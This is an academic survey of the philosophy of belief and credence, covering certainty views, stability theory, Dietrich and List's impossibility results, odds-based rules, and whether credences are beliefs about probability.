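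On another evening, she has the same evidence about the pharmacy, but her son has an asthma attack and his inhaler is empty. She can go to the pharmacy or to a hospital further away that never closes. Going to the hospital has a utility of 0. Going to the pharmacy has a utility of 1 if it is open, because it is nearer, and −1,000 if it is shut. If her credence that it is open is 1, going there has an expected utility of 1. If her credence is 0.98, the expected utility is 0.98 − 20 = −19.02, and she should go to the hospital.

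On Clarke's account, a person's credences depend partly on which possibilities she takes seriously in a context. When Ana wants toothpaste, she does not take seriously the possibility that the pharmacy closed early, so she has credence 1 that it is open and believes that it is. During the asthma attack she does take that possibility seriously, so her credence is 0.98, she no longer believes that the pharmacy is open, and she goes to the hospital. Clarke (2018) also argues, without relying on credences, that belief depends on context. What people can sincerely assert varies with the alternatives they are considering, so if sincere assertion expresses belief, belief must vary in the same way.

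In reply to the betting objection, Greco agrees with Clarke that having credence 1 does not commit a person to taking every bet, because the offer of a bet can change which possibilities she treats as live. He imagines players of a board game who take it for granted that a die will land on one of its six faces. Someone then offers each of them a bet that pays a nickel if it does but takes half their lifetime earnings if it balances on an edge. They start saying that it *might* land on an edge, though nobody has given them any evidence that dice do this. Philosophers of language commonly accept that the shared assumptions of a conversation shift in this way, and Greco sees no reason why one person's assumptions should not shift in the same way when she thinks the bet over alone.

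Greco answers the objection about updating with another example. You tell a friend that a party starts at eight, and he conditionalizes on what you said, so his credence that it starts at eight becomes 1. Later he remembers that it is a surprise party, where arriving late would be a disaster. His credence drops back below 1, and he checks the invitation. So people sometimes undo an update, and conditionalization is not the only way credences change. Someone who thinks the friend's credence was never 1 might say that he updated only on the fact that you *said* eight. But he could come to doubt that too, if enough depended on his having heard you correctly. Greco thinks that a person who never ruled anything out would have to spread her credences over far more possibilities than a human can keep track of.

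Still, conditionalization alone cannot undo an update. While Ana is thinking about toothpaste, her credence in early closing is 0, whether she would otherwise have thought it 2% or 30% likely. Her credences at that moment therefore don't determine that her credence against early closing will be 0.98 when her son falls ill. Some other feature of her mind must preserve this information. Clarke's remark that the same state of mind may amount to belief in one context and not in another suggests such a feature, but then that state persists across contexts rather than her credence at the moment.

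The first objection is also harder for Clarke and Greco to answer than the other two. When Ana compares her confidence that the pharmacy is open with her confidence that 1 + 1 = 2, and finds that she is surer of the sum, she is taking seriously the possibility that the pharmacy closed early. On their account, she therefore does not believe at that moment that the pharmacy is open. But she would more naturally say that she believes both and is surer of the sum.

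### Wedgwood's two kinds of credence

Wedgwood thinks that belief involves treating a proposition as certain, and that people also believe things they are not certain of. He illustrates the tension with an inference. Suppose you believe p with a credence of 0.9, and you know that q is 0.99 likely given p. (Ignore the possibility that q is true and p is false.) If you treat p as certain, your credence in q should be 0.99. If you treat p as 0.9 likely, it should be 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891. A single set of credences that did both would be incoherent.

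He therefore attributes two sets of credences to each person. *Theoretical* credences reflect how much justification she has, and *practical* credences are the ones she bases her decisions on. She can have a theoretical credence of 0.891 in q and a practical credence of 0.99. On his view, to believe a proposition outright is to be stably disposed to have a practical credence of 1 in it "for at least all normal practical purposes".

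This answers all three objections. Ana's theoretical credence that the pharmacy is open is 0.98 on both evenings, which is lower than her theoretical credence that 1 + 1 = 2. Her practical credence is 1 when she wants toothpaste and 0.98 when she needs the inhaler. If she finds the pharmacy dark, her theoretical credence can fall by ordinary conditionalization, and her practical credence can follow it.

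Whether Ana believes during the asthma attack that the pharmacy is open depends on what counts as a normal purpose. Wedgwood gives the example of a bet that pays $1 if Dublin is the capital of Ireland and otherwise has you tortured to death. He says you can decline it and still definitely believe that Dublin is the capital, because the bet is so abnormal. Fetching medicine for a child is much less unusual. If it is a normal purpose, Ana lacks the required disposition, so she does not believe that the pharmacy is open even when she sets out for toothpaste.

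Wedgwood argues that human beings need both practical and theoretical credences. To choose between a bus and a train from London to Oxford, he might consider just two possibilities, light traffic and heavy traffic. To calculate an expected value, he must treat it as certain that one of these will occur. But he has less justification for that than for an elementary truth of logic, because the bus could crash. So he needs a practical credence of 1 in something he should not be theoretically certain of. And if someone offers him a deadly bet on it, he needs something other than his practical credence to make him stop treating it as certain, because that credence gives no weight to the chance that he is wrong.

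Greco doubts that tracking justification would have any point if the result never affected what people plan or do. But on Wedgwood's account, the result does affect plans and actions indirectly, because theoretical credences govern which practical credences it is rational to have.

Wedgwood also proposes a rule for how they do so. A credence is worse the further it is from the truth, where a truth counts as 1 and a falsehood as 0. The practical situation determines how much worse. A rational person has the coherent set of practical credences with the lowest expected badness, calculated using her theoretical credences. If badness is the square of the distance from the truth, her practical credences will equal her theoretical ones. If it is the cube, they will be more cautious, and Ana's theoretical credence of 0.98 becomes a practical credence of 0.875. Wedgwood suggests that in most situations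 badness is the distance raised to some power between 1 and 2, such as 1.1, which makes practical credences more extreme than theoretical ones.

With a power of 1.1, Ana's practical credence is only about one part in 80 quadrillion short of 1. But with any power above 1, nobody whose theoretical credence is below 1 would have the practical credence of 1 that Wedgwood's definition of belief requires. Other measures avoid this. If a credence at distance d from the truth has a badness of d + 12d², for example, the best practical credence is exactly 1 whenever the theoretical credence is at least 25/26, or about 0.96. For a single proposition, this amounts to a threshold that depends on the stakes. It is not an ordinary threshold view, though, because practical credences must be coherent as a set. Someone who is certain that one of 100 tickets will win cannot have a practical credence of 1, for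 each ticket, that it will lose.

### Credence and the word "believes"

Another defence of the certainty view leaves credences as they are and lets the meaning of "believes" depend on context. Schwarz, in *Beliefs and thresholds* (2007), compares the word to "everyone". Just as "Everyone has left" usually concerns only the people at some party, "Fred believes that P" means that Fred gives credence 0 to every *relevant* possibility in which P is false. Suppose Fred is a sceptic who has credence 0.5 that he is a brain in a vat, and his credence that Mary threw away his wine is below 0.5. You can still truly say that he is angry with Mary because he believes she threw it away, since you are ignoring the possibilities in which he is a brain in a vat.

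On this proposal, the relevant context is that of the person describing Fred, whereas for Clarke it is the believer's own. Fred's credences never jump to 1, so he can update in the ordinary way. Closure still holds within any one context. The proposal also explains why "I believe it, but it may be false" sounds better than "It may be false, but I believe it". Once a speaker has mentioned that she may be wrong, she can no longer ignore that possibility.

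Schwarz says he does not know the exact rules for which possibilities a speaker may ignore. There must be some rules. Otherwise, a speaker could ignore every possibility in which the pharmacy is shut and then truly say that a man who is almost certain it is shut believes it is open. Wedgwood blocks a similar result by holding that no rational person has a practical credence of 1 in something to which she gives a theoretical credence below 0.5. A householder may budget as if her roof repairs will cost at least $25,000 while thinking they will almost certainly cost less, but she accepts the higher figure for planning and does not believe it. Schwarz cannot adopt Wedgwood's limit without giving up his own verdict about Fred and the wine.

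Moss (2019), in *Full Belief and Loose Speech*, compares belief reports to rounding. "Jones arrived at 3:00" is acceptable if she arrived at 2:58, unless the minutes matter. Likewise, "Smith believes that Jones smokes" conveys that Smith is close enough to certain for the purposes at hand. "I believe it will rain, but I'm not sure" is like "that space is empty, but it's not a vacuum", because in both sentences the second half applies a stricter standard than the first.

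Being close enough to certain does not always require a credence above some threshold. If Smith guesses that a jar holds 354 jellybeans, people may say he believes it, although his credence must be well below 0.5. Moss explains that Smith's state resembles certainty in the respect that matters here, because both would lead him to answer 354.

Moss treats the preface paradox in the same way. You look around a cinema and think that there are three hundred people there. One more person comes in, and you still think that there are three hundred. Nobody concludes from this that rational people have inconsistent beliefs. When an author believes each claim in her book and also believes that the book contains a mistake, she is close enough to certain of each, and her credences are coherent. We read the claims strictly only when we set them side by side and check their logic, and on that reading the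 author should give one up. This saves closure for certainty but not for ordinary belief reports, because a person can be close enough to certain of each of 500 claims and nowhere near certain of all of them together. Moss instead explains why closure seems obvious to anyone who stops to think about it.

### Stakes without credence 1

Weatherson agrees that beliefs depend on what is at stake, but he denies that they require credence 1. Roughly, he holds that to believe p is to have the same attitudes on every salient question as you have conditional on p. Ana's credence that the pharmacy is open is 0.98 on both evenings. When she wants toothpaste, she prefers to go to the pharmacy, and supposing that it is open doesn't change that preference, so she believes it is open. During the asthma attack, she prefers the hospital but would prefer the pharmacy on the supposition that it is open, so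 she does not believe it is open.

| Account | Credence when she wants toothpaste | Credence during the asthma attack | Does she believe it during the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke | 1 | 0.98 | No |
| Wedgwood | 0.98 theoretical, 1 practical | 0.98 theoretical, 0.98 practical | Yes, unless the errand is a normal purpose |
| Schwarz, Moss | 0.98 | 0.98 | Depends on the context of the report |
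| Weatherson | 0.98 | 0.98 | No |

The philosophers Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder object that a rational person should not lose a belief merely because her preferences or the stakes have changed. They call this principle Stability. Their example is Stella, who is extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam. It seems wrong to say that she stops believing this when someone offers her a bet in which she wins a penny if it is true and dies if it is false.

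Weatherson replies that it is worse to say Stella still believes that steel is stronger. She knows that if steel is stronger, taking the bet will win her a penny at no cost. If she also believes that steel is stronger, she should conclude that taking the bet will do so. She would like a penny, yet she rightly refuses the bet. So if she still believes that steel is stronger, either she fails to draw an obvious conclusion or she rationally refuses something she wants and believes to be free.

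This argument also applies to Wedgwood, who would say that Stella keeps her belief. He can answer that what she should do depends on her practical credences, not her standing beliefs, and that her practical credence for this bet is below 1. That makes her refusal rational, but it means that outright belief fails to guide action exactly when the stakes are abnormal.

Moss thinks that both sides of the dispute are partly right. Suppose Smith and Brown both believe that Jones earns exactly $149,682. Smith is advising Girl Scouts on whether Jones can afford cookies, and Brown is doing Jones's taxes. One can truly say that Smith believes Jones earns $150,000 and that Brown does not. But if Smith starts helping with the taxes, it would be misleading to say that this caused him to stop believing that Jones earns $150,000, because he has not changed his mind about what she earns. By the same reasoning,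 there is a sense in which Ana believes only on the first evening that the pharmacy is open, and a more basic sense in which her opinion about whether it is open never changes.

### What each account adds to credence

Moss and Schwarz come closest to a pure reduction. On their accounts, a report of Ana's belief can be true in one context and false in another without any difference in her mind, because the ingredient they add to credence belongs to the interpretation of the report. Moss says that ordinary belief reports could be true even of a robot that thought only in exact probabilities. Wedgwood also offers a reduction, but only to practical credence, and to complete it he needs a second kind of credence, a disposition and a notion of normal purposes.

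It is less clear that Clarke and Greco reduce belief to credence. In *Are Credences Different from Beliefs?* (2022), Clarke and Staffel debate Clarke's later comparison of beliefs to circles and credences to ellipses, on which belief is a special case of credence. But a special case need not be less basic than the general one, and Staffel replies that we should distinguish states of mind from the models that represent them. Greco instead explains credence 1 in terms of belief. Beliefs first rule out most possibilities, and credences then divide up those that remain. Everything a person believes is true in all the remaining possibilities, so it gets credence 1 *because* she believes it. Reversing this order would require explaining, without mentioning belief, what it is to stop taking a possibility seriously.

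Schwarz and Weatherson both suggest a way to do that by appealing to what makes no difference to a person's choices. In a comment on Schwarz's proposal, Weatherson claimed that his own version has an advantage because, on it, a person's degrees of belief also determine when she will gain or lose a belief as circumstances change. He thought the certainty view has to describe those dispositions separately.

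Weatherson has since become less confident that his own account is a reduction. His original definition implies that he believes the number of games the Detroit Tigers won in 1976 is not a multiple of 3, because this is about two-thirds likely and makes no difference to anything he cares about. To avoid this result, he now also requires that there be some decision for which the believer would leave out the possibility that the proposition is false. But how someone sets out a decision is not obviously a fact about her credences and preferences. Weatherson compares a belief to a column missing from a decision table, which he says is different from a column having a probability of 0.98 instead of 0.97.

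## Can any rule derive logically coherent beliefs from credences?

With a fixed threshold below 1, a rational person can have inconsistent beliefs about a lottery. Requiring credence 1 avoids this, but people seem to believe many things they are not certain of. Some philosophers have therefore looked for a rule that turns any coherent set of credences into consistent beliefs that satisfy closure, without requiring certainty. Dietrich and List (2018), in *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs*, proved that no such rule can determine whether someone believes a proposition from her credence in that proposition alone.

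### Four conditions that conflict

Dietrich and List consider a set of propositions, X, and a rule that takes a person's credences in them and returns her belief set, which contains the members of X that she believes. They ask whether any rule satisfies four conditions:

- *Universal domain.* The rule returns a belief set for every probabilistically coherent assignment of credences to X.
- *Belief consistency and completeness.* Every belief set that the rule returns is consistent and contains, for each proposition in X, either that proposition or its negation.
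- *Propositionwise independence.* If two assignments give a proposition the same credence, it belongs to both of the resulting belief sets or to neither.
- *Certainty preservation.* If an assignment gives every proposition in X a credence of 0 or 1, the belief set contains those with credence 1 and none with credence 0.

Universal domain means that the rule must handle even awkward credences, such as those of someone thinking about a lottery. Completeness means that the person never suspends judgment on anything in X. Under propositionwise independence, whether she believes that it will rain depends only on her credence in rain, though the standard for rain may differ from the standard for snow. Certainty preservation is a weak condition, because it applies only to someone who has no doubts about anything in X.

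A threshold rule can satisfy all four conditions if X contains just one proposition and its negation. But Dietrich and List prove that no rule satisfies all four if X is closed under negation and conjunction and contains more than one pair of a contingent proposition (one that could be true or false) and its negation.

A race between Amy, Ben and Cal, which exactly one of them will win, is enough to produce the conflict. Consider three sets of credences that a spectator might have:

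| Amy | Ben | Cal | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | She believes "Amy will win" exactly if she believes "Amy or Cal will win" |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | She believes "Amy or Cal will win" exactly if she believes "Cal will win" |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | She believes "Cal will win" exactly if she believes "Ben or Cal will win" |

In the first row, her credence that Cal will win is 0. Certainty preservation and independence imply that she never believes a proposition to which she gives credence 0, so by completeness she believes that Cal will lose. If she also believes that Amy or Cal will win, her beliefs entail that Amy will win. She then believes that too, because a consistent and complete belief set contains whatever its members entail. The same reasoning applies to the other rows.

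Each proposition in the last column has a credence of 0.5 in its row. By independence, whether she believes it at that credence cannot change from row to row, so we can link the rows and conclude that, at a credence of 0.5, she believes that Amy will win if and only if she believes that Ben or Cal will. These two propositions are negations of each other, and in the first row both have a credence of 0.5. So she believes either both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete.

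Dietrich and List's own proof uses voting theory. They treat a credence as the share of a committee that accepts a proposition. A rule that satisfied their conditions could then turn any committee's votes into a consistent and complete collective opinion. A theorem closely related to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that, under the corresponding conditions, the only way to do this is to copy the opinions of one fixed member. But a rule that uses only the shares cannot single out a member, because the shares don't record who voted for what.

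### What each escape gives up

Completeness is the obvious condition to drop, since having no opinion on a proposition isn't irrational. Dietrich and List agree, and say they included it mainly for the purpose of analysis. But they show that if closure replaces it and the other conditions stay, the only possible rule is to believe exactly the propositions with credence 1.

The race shows why. Reasoning like that in the table implies that the standard for belief must be the same for every contingent proposition about the winner. Suppose that a credence of 0.95 is enough. If the spectator's credences in Amy, Ben and Cal are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, she believes that Amy will lose and that Ben will lose, and so, by closure, that Cal will win. So 0.90 is also enough. The same argument with credences of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80 shows that 0.80 is enough, and repeating it twice more lowers the standard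 to 0.60 and then 0.20. But then, with credences of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60, she would believe both that Amy will win and that Ben will win. Any starting point below 1 leads to a contradiction, because its distance from 1 doubles at each step. Unlike the lottery paradox, which needs more tickets as the threshold rises, this argument never needs more than three runners.

Dietrich and List go through the other ways out as well.

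| Condition given up | What becomes possible | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Thresholds, for people with suitable credences | The rule does not apply to anyone else |
| Completeness, keeping closure | Believing what has credence 1 | No belief without certainty |
| Completeness and closure | Thresholds high enough for the propositions in X | People need not believe what their beliefs jointly entail |
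| Consistency, except in small sets of beliefs | Any high threshold | Large sets of beliefs may conflict |
| Propositionwise independence | Rules that use several credences at once | Belief in one proposition depends on credences in others |
| Certainty preservation | In a finite algebra, the same beliefs whatever the credences | Beliefs do not respond to credences at all |

The threshold needed to guarantee consistency depends on how the propositions are connected. If X contains three unrelated claims, their conjunction, and the negations of all four, any threshold that requires a credence above 3/4 guarantees it.

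Dietrich and List prefer to give up propositionwise independence, because propositions bear on one another. But dropping it does not guarantee sensible beliefs. Suppose that three possibilities are equally likely, and that in each a different one of three claims is false and the other two are true. Each claim then has a credence of 2/3. A rule could treat these claims as premises, accept each one whose credence is at least 2/3, and add whatever follows from them. A person who followed this rule would believe the conjunction of all three claims, though her credence in it is 0. A good rule needs some way to keep the consequences of a person's beliefs probable.

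### Leitgeb's stability theory

Hannes Leitgeb's proposal derives logically coherent beliefs from credences by using stable propositions. A proposition is stable if its probability stays above one half when we suppose anything that is compatible with it and has nonzero probability. A person takes a stable proposition as her strongest belief and believes whatever it entails. Her beliefs are then consistent and satisfy closure, and each has a probability above one half.

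In a finite model where every world has nonzero probability, a proposition is stable exactly when each world in which it is true is more probable than all the worlds in which it is false put together. The supposition that lowers the proposition's probability most leaves only the least probable world where it is true and every world where it is false. If that one world is more probable than the others combined, the proposition's probability stays above one half.

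Suppose that the spectator's credences in Amy, Ben and Cal are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Who will win | Least probable world where it is true | Total of worlds where it is false | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | 0.6 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Amy or Ben | 0.3 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Amy or Cal | 0.1 | 0.3 | No |
| Amy, Ben or Cal | 0.1 | 0 | Yes |

"Amy or Cal" is more probable than "Amy" but is not stable, because its probability falls from 0.7 to 0.25 if we suppose that Amy loses. The spectator can still believe it because it follows from her belief that Amy will win, and only her strongest belief has to be stable.

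If her strongest belief is that Amy will win, she believes exactly those propositions in which her credence is at least 0.6. If her strongest belief is that Amy or Ben will win, the threshold is 0.9. In both cases she satisfies the Lockean thesis and closure together. With a threshold of 0.7, she would believe that Amy or Ben will win and that Amy or Cal will win, but not that Amy will win, which follows from those two beliefs. So Leitgeb can keep a threshold, but he has to fit it to the person's credences as a whole, and no single threshold below 1 works for everyone.

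In a fair lottery with 100 tickets, each ticket has a 0.01 probability of winning. Any proposition that rules out even one ticket winning has a probability of at least 0.01 of being false, and no single world is more probable than that. The only stable proposition is therefore that one of the 100 tickets will win. On Leitgeb's theory, a player who divides the possibilities by ticket cannot believe that hers will lose.

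But she could instead divide the possibilities into "my ticket wins", with a probability of 0.01, and "my ticket does not win", with 0.99. Then the second is stable, and she can believe it. Her credence that she will lose is 0.99 under both divisions, so what she can believe depends on how she divides the possibilities.

Even an irrelevant distinction can change which propositions are stable. Suppose the spectator at the race also has a ticket in a fair raffle with 100 tickets, and now considers the winner of the race and the winner of the raffle together, which makes 300 possibilities. Each possibility in which Amy wins has a probability of 0.006, while those in which she loses have a total probability of 0.4, so "Amy will win" is no longer stable. Neither is "Amy or Ben will win", and the spectator is left with no belief about the race except that someone will win it.

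### Lin and Kelly's odds rule

A rule must also give sensible results when people learn things. Consider an unfair lottery in which ticket 1 has a 1/2 probability of winning and tickets 2 and 3 have 1/4 each. With a threshold of 3/4, you believe that ticket 2 will lose and that ticket 3 will lose, and so, by closure, that ticket 1 will win. You then learn that the organisers have withdrawn ticket 3. The probability that ticket 1 will win rises to 2/3, but the probability that ticket 2 will lose falls to 2/3, which is below the threshold. You therefore stop believing that ticket 1 will win.

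This is one of two puzzles that Lin and Kelly (2012) raise for thresholds in *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning*. They want a rule that lets people reason with their beliefs alone when they learn something new, and still get the same result as if they had first conditionalized their credences and then applied the rule.

Their solution, which builds on work by Isaac Levi and Yoav Shoham, uses the odds between competing answers to a question. You rule out an answer if the most probable answer is more than *q* times as probable as that one, where *q* reflects how cautious you are, and you believe that one of the remaining answers is true. In the race, the odds are 2 to 1 for Amy over Ben and 6 to 1 for Amy over Cal. If *q* is 4, you rule out Cal and believe that Amy or Ben will win. You can't believe a contradiction under this rule, because it never rules out the most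 probable answer.

Conditionalization does not change the odds between the answers it leaves open. So to update your beliefs, you need only remember which answers were more than *q* times as probable as which others. When you learn something, you cross out the answers it excludes, then rule out any remaining answer if another remaining answer was more than *q* times as probable. In the unfair lottery, the odds between tickets 1 and 2 are 2 to 1 both before and after the organisers withdraw ticket 3, so if those odds were enough to rule out ticket 2 before, they still are.

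The rule therefore satisfies two attractive principles. The first is that learning something a belief entails never makes you give up that belief. The second, which Lin and Kelly call Case Reasoning, is that you already believe a proposition if you would believe it on learning that some other claim is true and would also believe it on learning that the claim is false.

The rule does not satisfy Preservation, the principle that you should keep all your beliefs when you learn something compatible with them. Lin and Kelly argue that it should not. Suppose you know that at most one of two friends, Nogot and Havit, owns a Ford, and Nogot has shown you car keys. Your credences are 0.70 that Nogot owns one, 0.17 that Havit does and 0.13 that neither does. If *q* is 5, you rule out "neither" and believe that one of them owns a Ford. Then you learn that Nogot was only pretending to own one. This is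 compatible with your belief, but it removes your main reason for it, and the odds between "Havit" and "neither" are only about 1.3 to 1. It seems reasonable to give up the belief, as the rule requires. On Leitgeb's approach, someone with the same starting belief may keep it and conclude that Havit owns a Ford, even though their credence that he does is only 0.57.

Preservation is one of the axioms of AGM, the standard theory of belief revision, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Another is Inclusion, which limits your new beliefs to what your old beliefs and the new information jointly entail. Lin and Kelly prove that no rule meeting some mild conditions can satisfy both axioms and match conditionalization. Their own rule satisfies Inclusion.

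Leitgeb's original rule, on which people believe the strongest stable proposition, instead keeps Preservation when they update by conditionalization. But under this rule you can fail to believe something that you would believe whichever of two answers you learned. Mierzewski (2025), in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, gives the example of a ball drawn from an urn of four red, three green and three blue balls. If you learn that the ball is not green, the probability of red rises to 4/7, so you believe that it is red and therefore not blue. If you learn that it is green, you also believe that it is not blue. Before you learn either, though, the only stable proposition is that the ball is red, green or blue, so you do not believe that it is not blue.

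A variation on the race shows how Inclusion fails. If the spectator's credences in Amy, Ben and Cal winning are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the strongest stable proposition is that Amy or Ben will win. If she then learns for certain that Amy or Ben will win, her credence that Amy will win rises to about 0.53. She now believes that Amy will win, even though she already believed what she learned.

Mierzewski offers a possible defence of such results. What you should believe now need not match what you would believe after actually learning something, because you have not learned it yet. This explains why your beliefs might change when someone tells you the colour of the ball. It is less helpful when you reason about the urn on your own, since you already know that the ball is either green or not green and can work through both cases.

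### Does belief depend on the question?

Lin and Kelly's rule also depends on how a person divides the possibilities. In the fair lottery, no ticket is more probable than any other, so someone who asks which ticket will win rules none out. If she asks whether her own ticket will win, the odds are 99 to 1 against, so for any *q* below 99 she believes it will lose. The raffle does not affect her beliefs about the race, however, because it divides each runner's probability in the same way, leaving the odds unchanged.

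A natural objection is that two people with the same ticket and the same evidence should not disagree about whether it will lose merely because one has asked "Will it win?" and the other "Which ticket will win?" This dependence on the question also limits what the rules achieve. Someone could ask of each ticket in turn whether it will win, and believe each time that it will not. Together, her answers would be inconsistent with her knowledge that one ticket will win, so closure holds only among the answers to one question.

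The reply is that believing something means having settled a question. Someone who wonders which of 100 tickets will win has equally good candidates and no reason to exclude any of them, but if she wonders only whether to plan for a win, she has one very good answer. Dietrich and List note that Leitgeb accepts and defends "a strong form of sensitivity of belief to context". On this view, a person who tries to combine her answers about all 100 tickets has moved to the larger question of which ticket will win, and relative to that question she no longer believes them.

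This reply is more convincing for conclusions people draw while considering a question than for beliefs they keep afterwards. A player who has told her family not to expect any money does not seem to change her mind when someone asks which ticket will win.

But this dependence is hard to avoid. Suppose that how someone divides the possibilities can never affect whether she believes a proposition. Then we can divide them into just that proposition and its negation, so only her credence in the proposition can matter. This is propositionwise independence again, and by Dietrich and List's theorem, closure then lets her believe only propositions to which she gives credence 1. In a companion paper, Lin and Kelly prove several related results against requiring that acceptance not depend on the question.

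The objection does not favour another rule of the same kind. Anyone who accepts the objection must either give up closure, as many Lockeans do, or require certainty for belief. One could try to avoid this choice by always using the finest division that a person can draw, but the raffle shows that she might then believe very little on Leitgeb's theory.

### Reduction or constraint?

Dietrich and List observe that propositionwise independence would have made a reduction simple, because a person's credence in rain alone would determine whether she believed that it would rain. Without it, defenders of the credence-first view have to say that belief reduces to a person's credences as a whole, an option that Jackson lists alongside the threshold and certainty views. If belief also depends on the question being considered, it has to reduce to credences together with that question.

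Even a rule that fixes beliefs in this way may describe only rational people. All of these rules start from coherent credences, so they do not apply to someone who is 0.6 confident that Amy will win and 0.5 confident that she won't. That person may still believe that Amy will win, and a reduction of belief would have to explain what that belief consists in.

Leitgeb's position has changed. In *Reducing Belief Simpliciter to Degrees of Belief* (2013), his rule determines a person's beliefs from her credences and the threshold for stability. With credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, she must believe that Amy will win. In *The Stability of Belief* (2017), he instead presents a joint theory of how rational belief and rational credence should fit together, and stays neutral on whether one reduces to the other. He now requires only that a person's strongest belief be stable, so two rational people with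 these same credences can differ, one believing that Amy will win and the other only that Amy or Ben will.

Treating the connection as a constraint does not make the conflict go away, however. Dietrich (2022), in *Categorical versus graded beliefs*, describes a later theorem that he proved with List, which does not assume that credences determine beliefs. It assumes only that some combinations of the two are rational and others are not. Six conditions on these combinations turn out to be incompatible:

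1. Beliefs are consistent and satisfy closure.
2. Credences obey the laws of probability.
3. Any credences that obey those laws are rational in combination with at least some beliefs.
4. A person believes whatever has credence 1.
5. Some credences require belief in a proposition that has a credence below 1.
6. Whether a person's credences require her to believe a proposition depends only on her credence in that proposition.

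Dietrich thinks we should give up the sixth condition, unless we replace probabilities with another measure of confidence, such as the one in Wolfgang Spohn's ranking theory. A dualist could reject the fifth instead and say that credences below 1 permit belief but never require it. But then someone could be 0.999 confident that it will rain and still be rational in not believing it.

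## Are credences beliefs about probability?

Leitgeb, Lin and Kelly start from a person's credences and ask what she believes. Belief-first theorists instead explain credences in terms of outright beliefs. On the simplest such view, to be 60% confident that it will rain is to believe outright that rain is 60% probable.

On the traditional view, someone who is 60% confident of rain and someone who is 10% confident of it have different attitudes to the proposition that it will rain. On the belief-first view, they have the same attitude, belief, to different propositions about the probability of rain. Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024) say in *Belief about Probability* that the degree is part of what the person believes, not part of the attitude. If they are right, an ordinary belief about the likelihood of falling guides Sam at the edge of the chasm, and outright belief is the only kind of belief.

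### Which probability?

Many philosophers deny that credences are beliefs about probability because none of the several meanings of "probability" seems suitable. Moon and Jackson discuss an example from David Christensen, in which you have a credence of 0.4 that a student called Jocko cheated in Friday's test. If this credence is a belief about your own degree of confidence, the account is circular, because it explains the credence as a belief about itself. It also gets the subject wrong, since you are thinking about Jocko and not about your own mind. If the credence is a belief about a frequency, it must be something like the belief that 40% of a certain group of students cheated. But you can suspect Jocko without having any such group in mind.

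Treating credences as beliefs about physical chance works no better. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, gives the example of Amy, who has a credence of 0.5 that her package has arrived. Amy knows that the chance is now 0 or 1, because the package has either arrived or not. The same problem arises for future events. Suppose you know that a coin is biased 3 to 1, but not whether it favours heads or tails. Carr (2019) observes in *Subjective Probability and the Content/Attitude Distinction* that you then think the chance of heads is either 0.75 or 0.25, though your credence in heads may well be 0.5.

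The remaining candidate is evidential probability, the degree to which a body of evidence supports a proposition. In Buchanan and Dogramaci's example, the toss of a fair coin decides whether a second coin will have two heads or two tails. Once the first coin has landed, the chance that the second will land heads is 0 or 1, and people's confidence in heads could be anything. But if you know only how the game works, your evidence supports heads to degree 1/2. In the same everyday sense, Moon and Jackson's character Fred can say, before working it out, that 567 × 123 = 69,741 is very unlikely but possible, even though the equation is correct.

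Evidence may not always determine such a probability. Lennertz asks how probable it is, given what we know, that it rained in Rome on a particular day two thousand years ago. Buchanan and Dogramaci reply that their view needs evidential probabilities only where people have credences. If you have no precise credence that it will be raining in Paris exactly a hundred years from now, you can deny that there is a precise probability for you to have a belief about. They do assume that one body of evidence never gives a proposition two different probabilities, such as both 10% and 25% for rain.

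### Moon and Jackson's version

Moon and Jackson hold that having a given credence in a proposition is the same as believing a second proposition, formed by adding a word or phrase such as "probably" to the first. The added word or phrase doesn't have to include a number, and they allow words such as "might", which don't specify how probable something is.

| Credence | Belief |
|---|---|
| 0.6 that it will rain | It is 0.6 likely that it will rain |
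| High, but not exact | It will probably rain |
| Some credence above 0 | It might rain |
| 0 | It is impossible that it will rain |
| Higher in rain than in snow | Rain is more likely than snow |

The wider range helps answer an objection from Julia Staffel, who points out that someone can have a degree of confidence in a proposition without having decided how probable it is. Moon and Jackson reply that such a person may still believe that the proposition might be true, and that this belief amounts to some credence above 0.

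Their identity claim entails a weaker one, which they call Biconditional: a person has a certain credence in a proposition if and only if she has the corresponding belief about its probability. Much of their evidence supports Biconditional directly. "Fred is confident that it will rain, but he doesn't believe that rain is likely" sounds contradictory, and would be if Biconditional were true, though they grant that a sentence can sound contradictory for other reasons. Someone who believes that a proposition is 0.7 probable will also tend to bet on it just as someone with a credence of 0.7 would. Lennertz treats this match in behaviour as a requirement on the view rather than a reason to accept it.

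The identity claim would also explain how a credence can amount to knowledge. If you know that a coin is fair, your credence of 0.5 in heads seems more like knowledge than like a lucky guess. On Moon and Jackson's view, it is the knowledge that the probability of heads is 0.5.

Of the two authors, only Moon holds the view. Jackson, a dualist, agrees that philosophers have dismissed it too quickly but has since published an argument against it.

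### Lost disagreement

Suppose Rosa rolls a fair die under a cup and doesn't look. Her credence that it landed on an even number is 1/2. Tom has seen just enough to know that the number is above 3. Two of the three remaining numbers are even, so his credence is 2/3. If Rosa says "It's 50% likely to be even", Tom can reply "No, it's more likely than that."

In a footnote, Moon and Jackson stipulate that the relevant belief is about what is probable given the believer's own evidence. Rosa then believes that "even" is 1/2 likely on Rosa's evidence, and Tom believes that it is 2/3 likely on Tom's. Both are right, so Tom is not denying what Rosa believes. If Tom tells Rosa what he saw, she will seem to change her mind, but her new belief will be consistent with her old one. Philosophers call this the problem of lost disagreement.

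Mark Schroeder proved that having a credence of 1/2 in "even" can't consist in believing one ordinary proposition, the same for everyone whatever their evidence. Suppose that anyone who believed some proposition *q* would thereby have a credence of 1/2 in "even". If *q* is compatible with the number being even, someone could be certain of both, and she would believe *q* but have a credence of 1 in "even". If *q* is compatible with the number being odd, someone could be certain of both of those, and her credence in "even" would be 0. So *q* is compatible with neither, which makes it a contradiction. In *Triviality Results for Probabilistic Modals*, Goldstein proves related results, assuming that the meaning of a sentence containing "probably" is a set of possible worlds.

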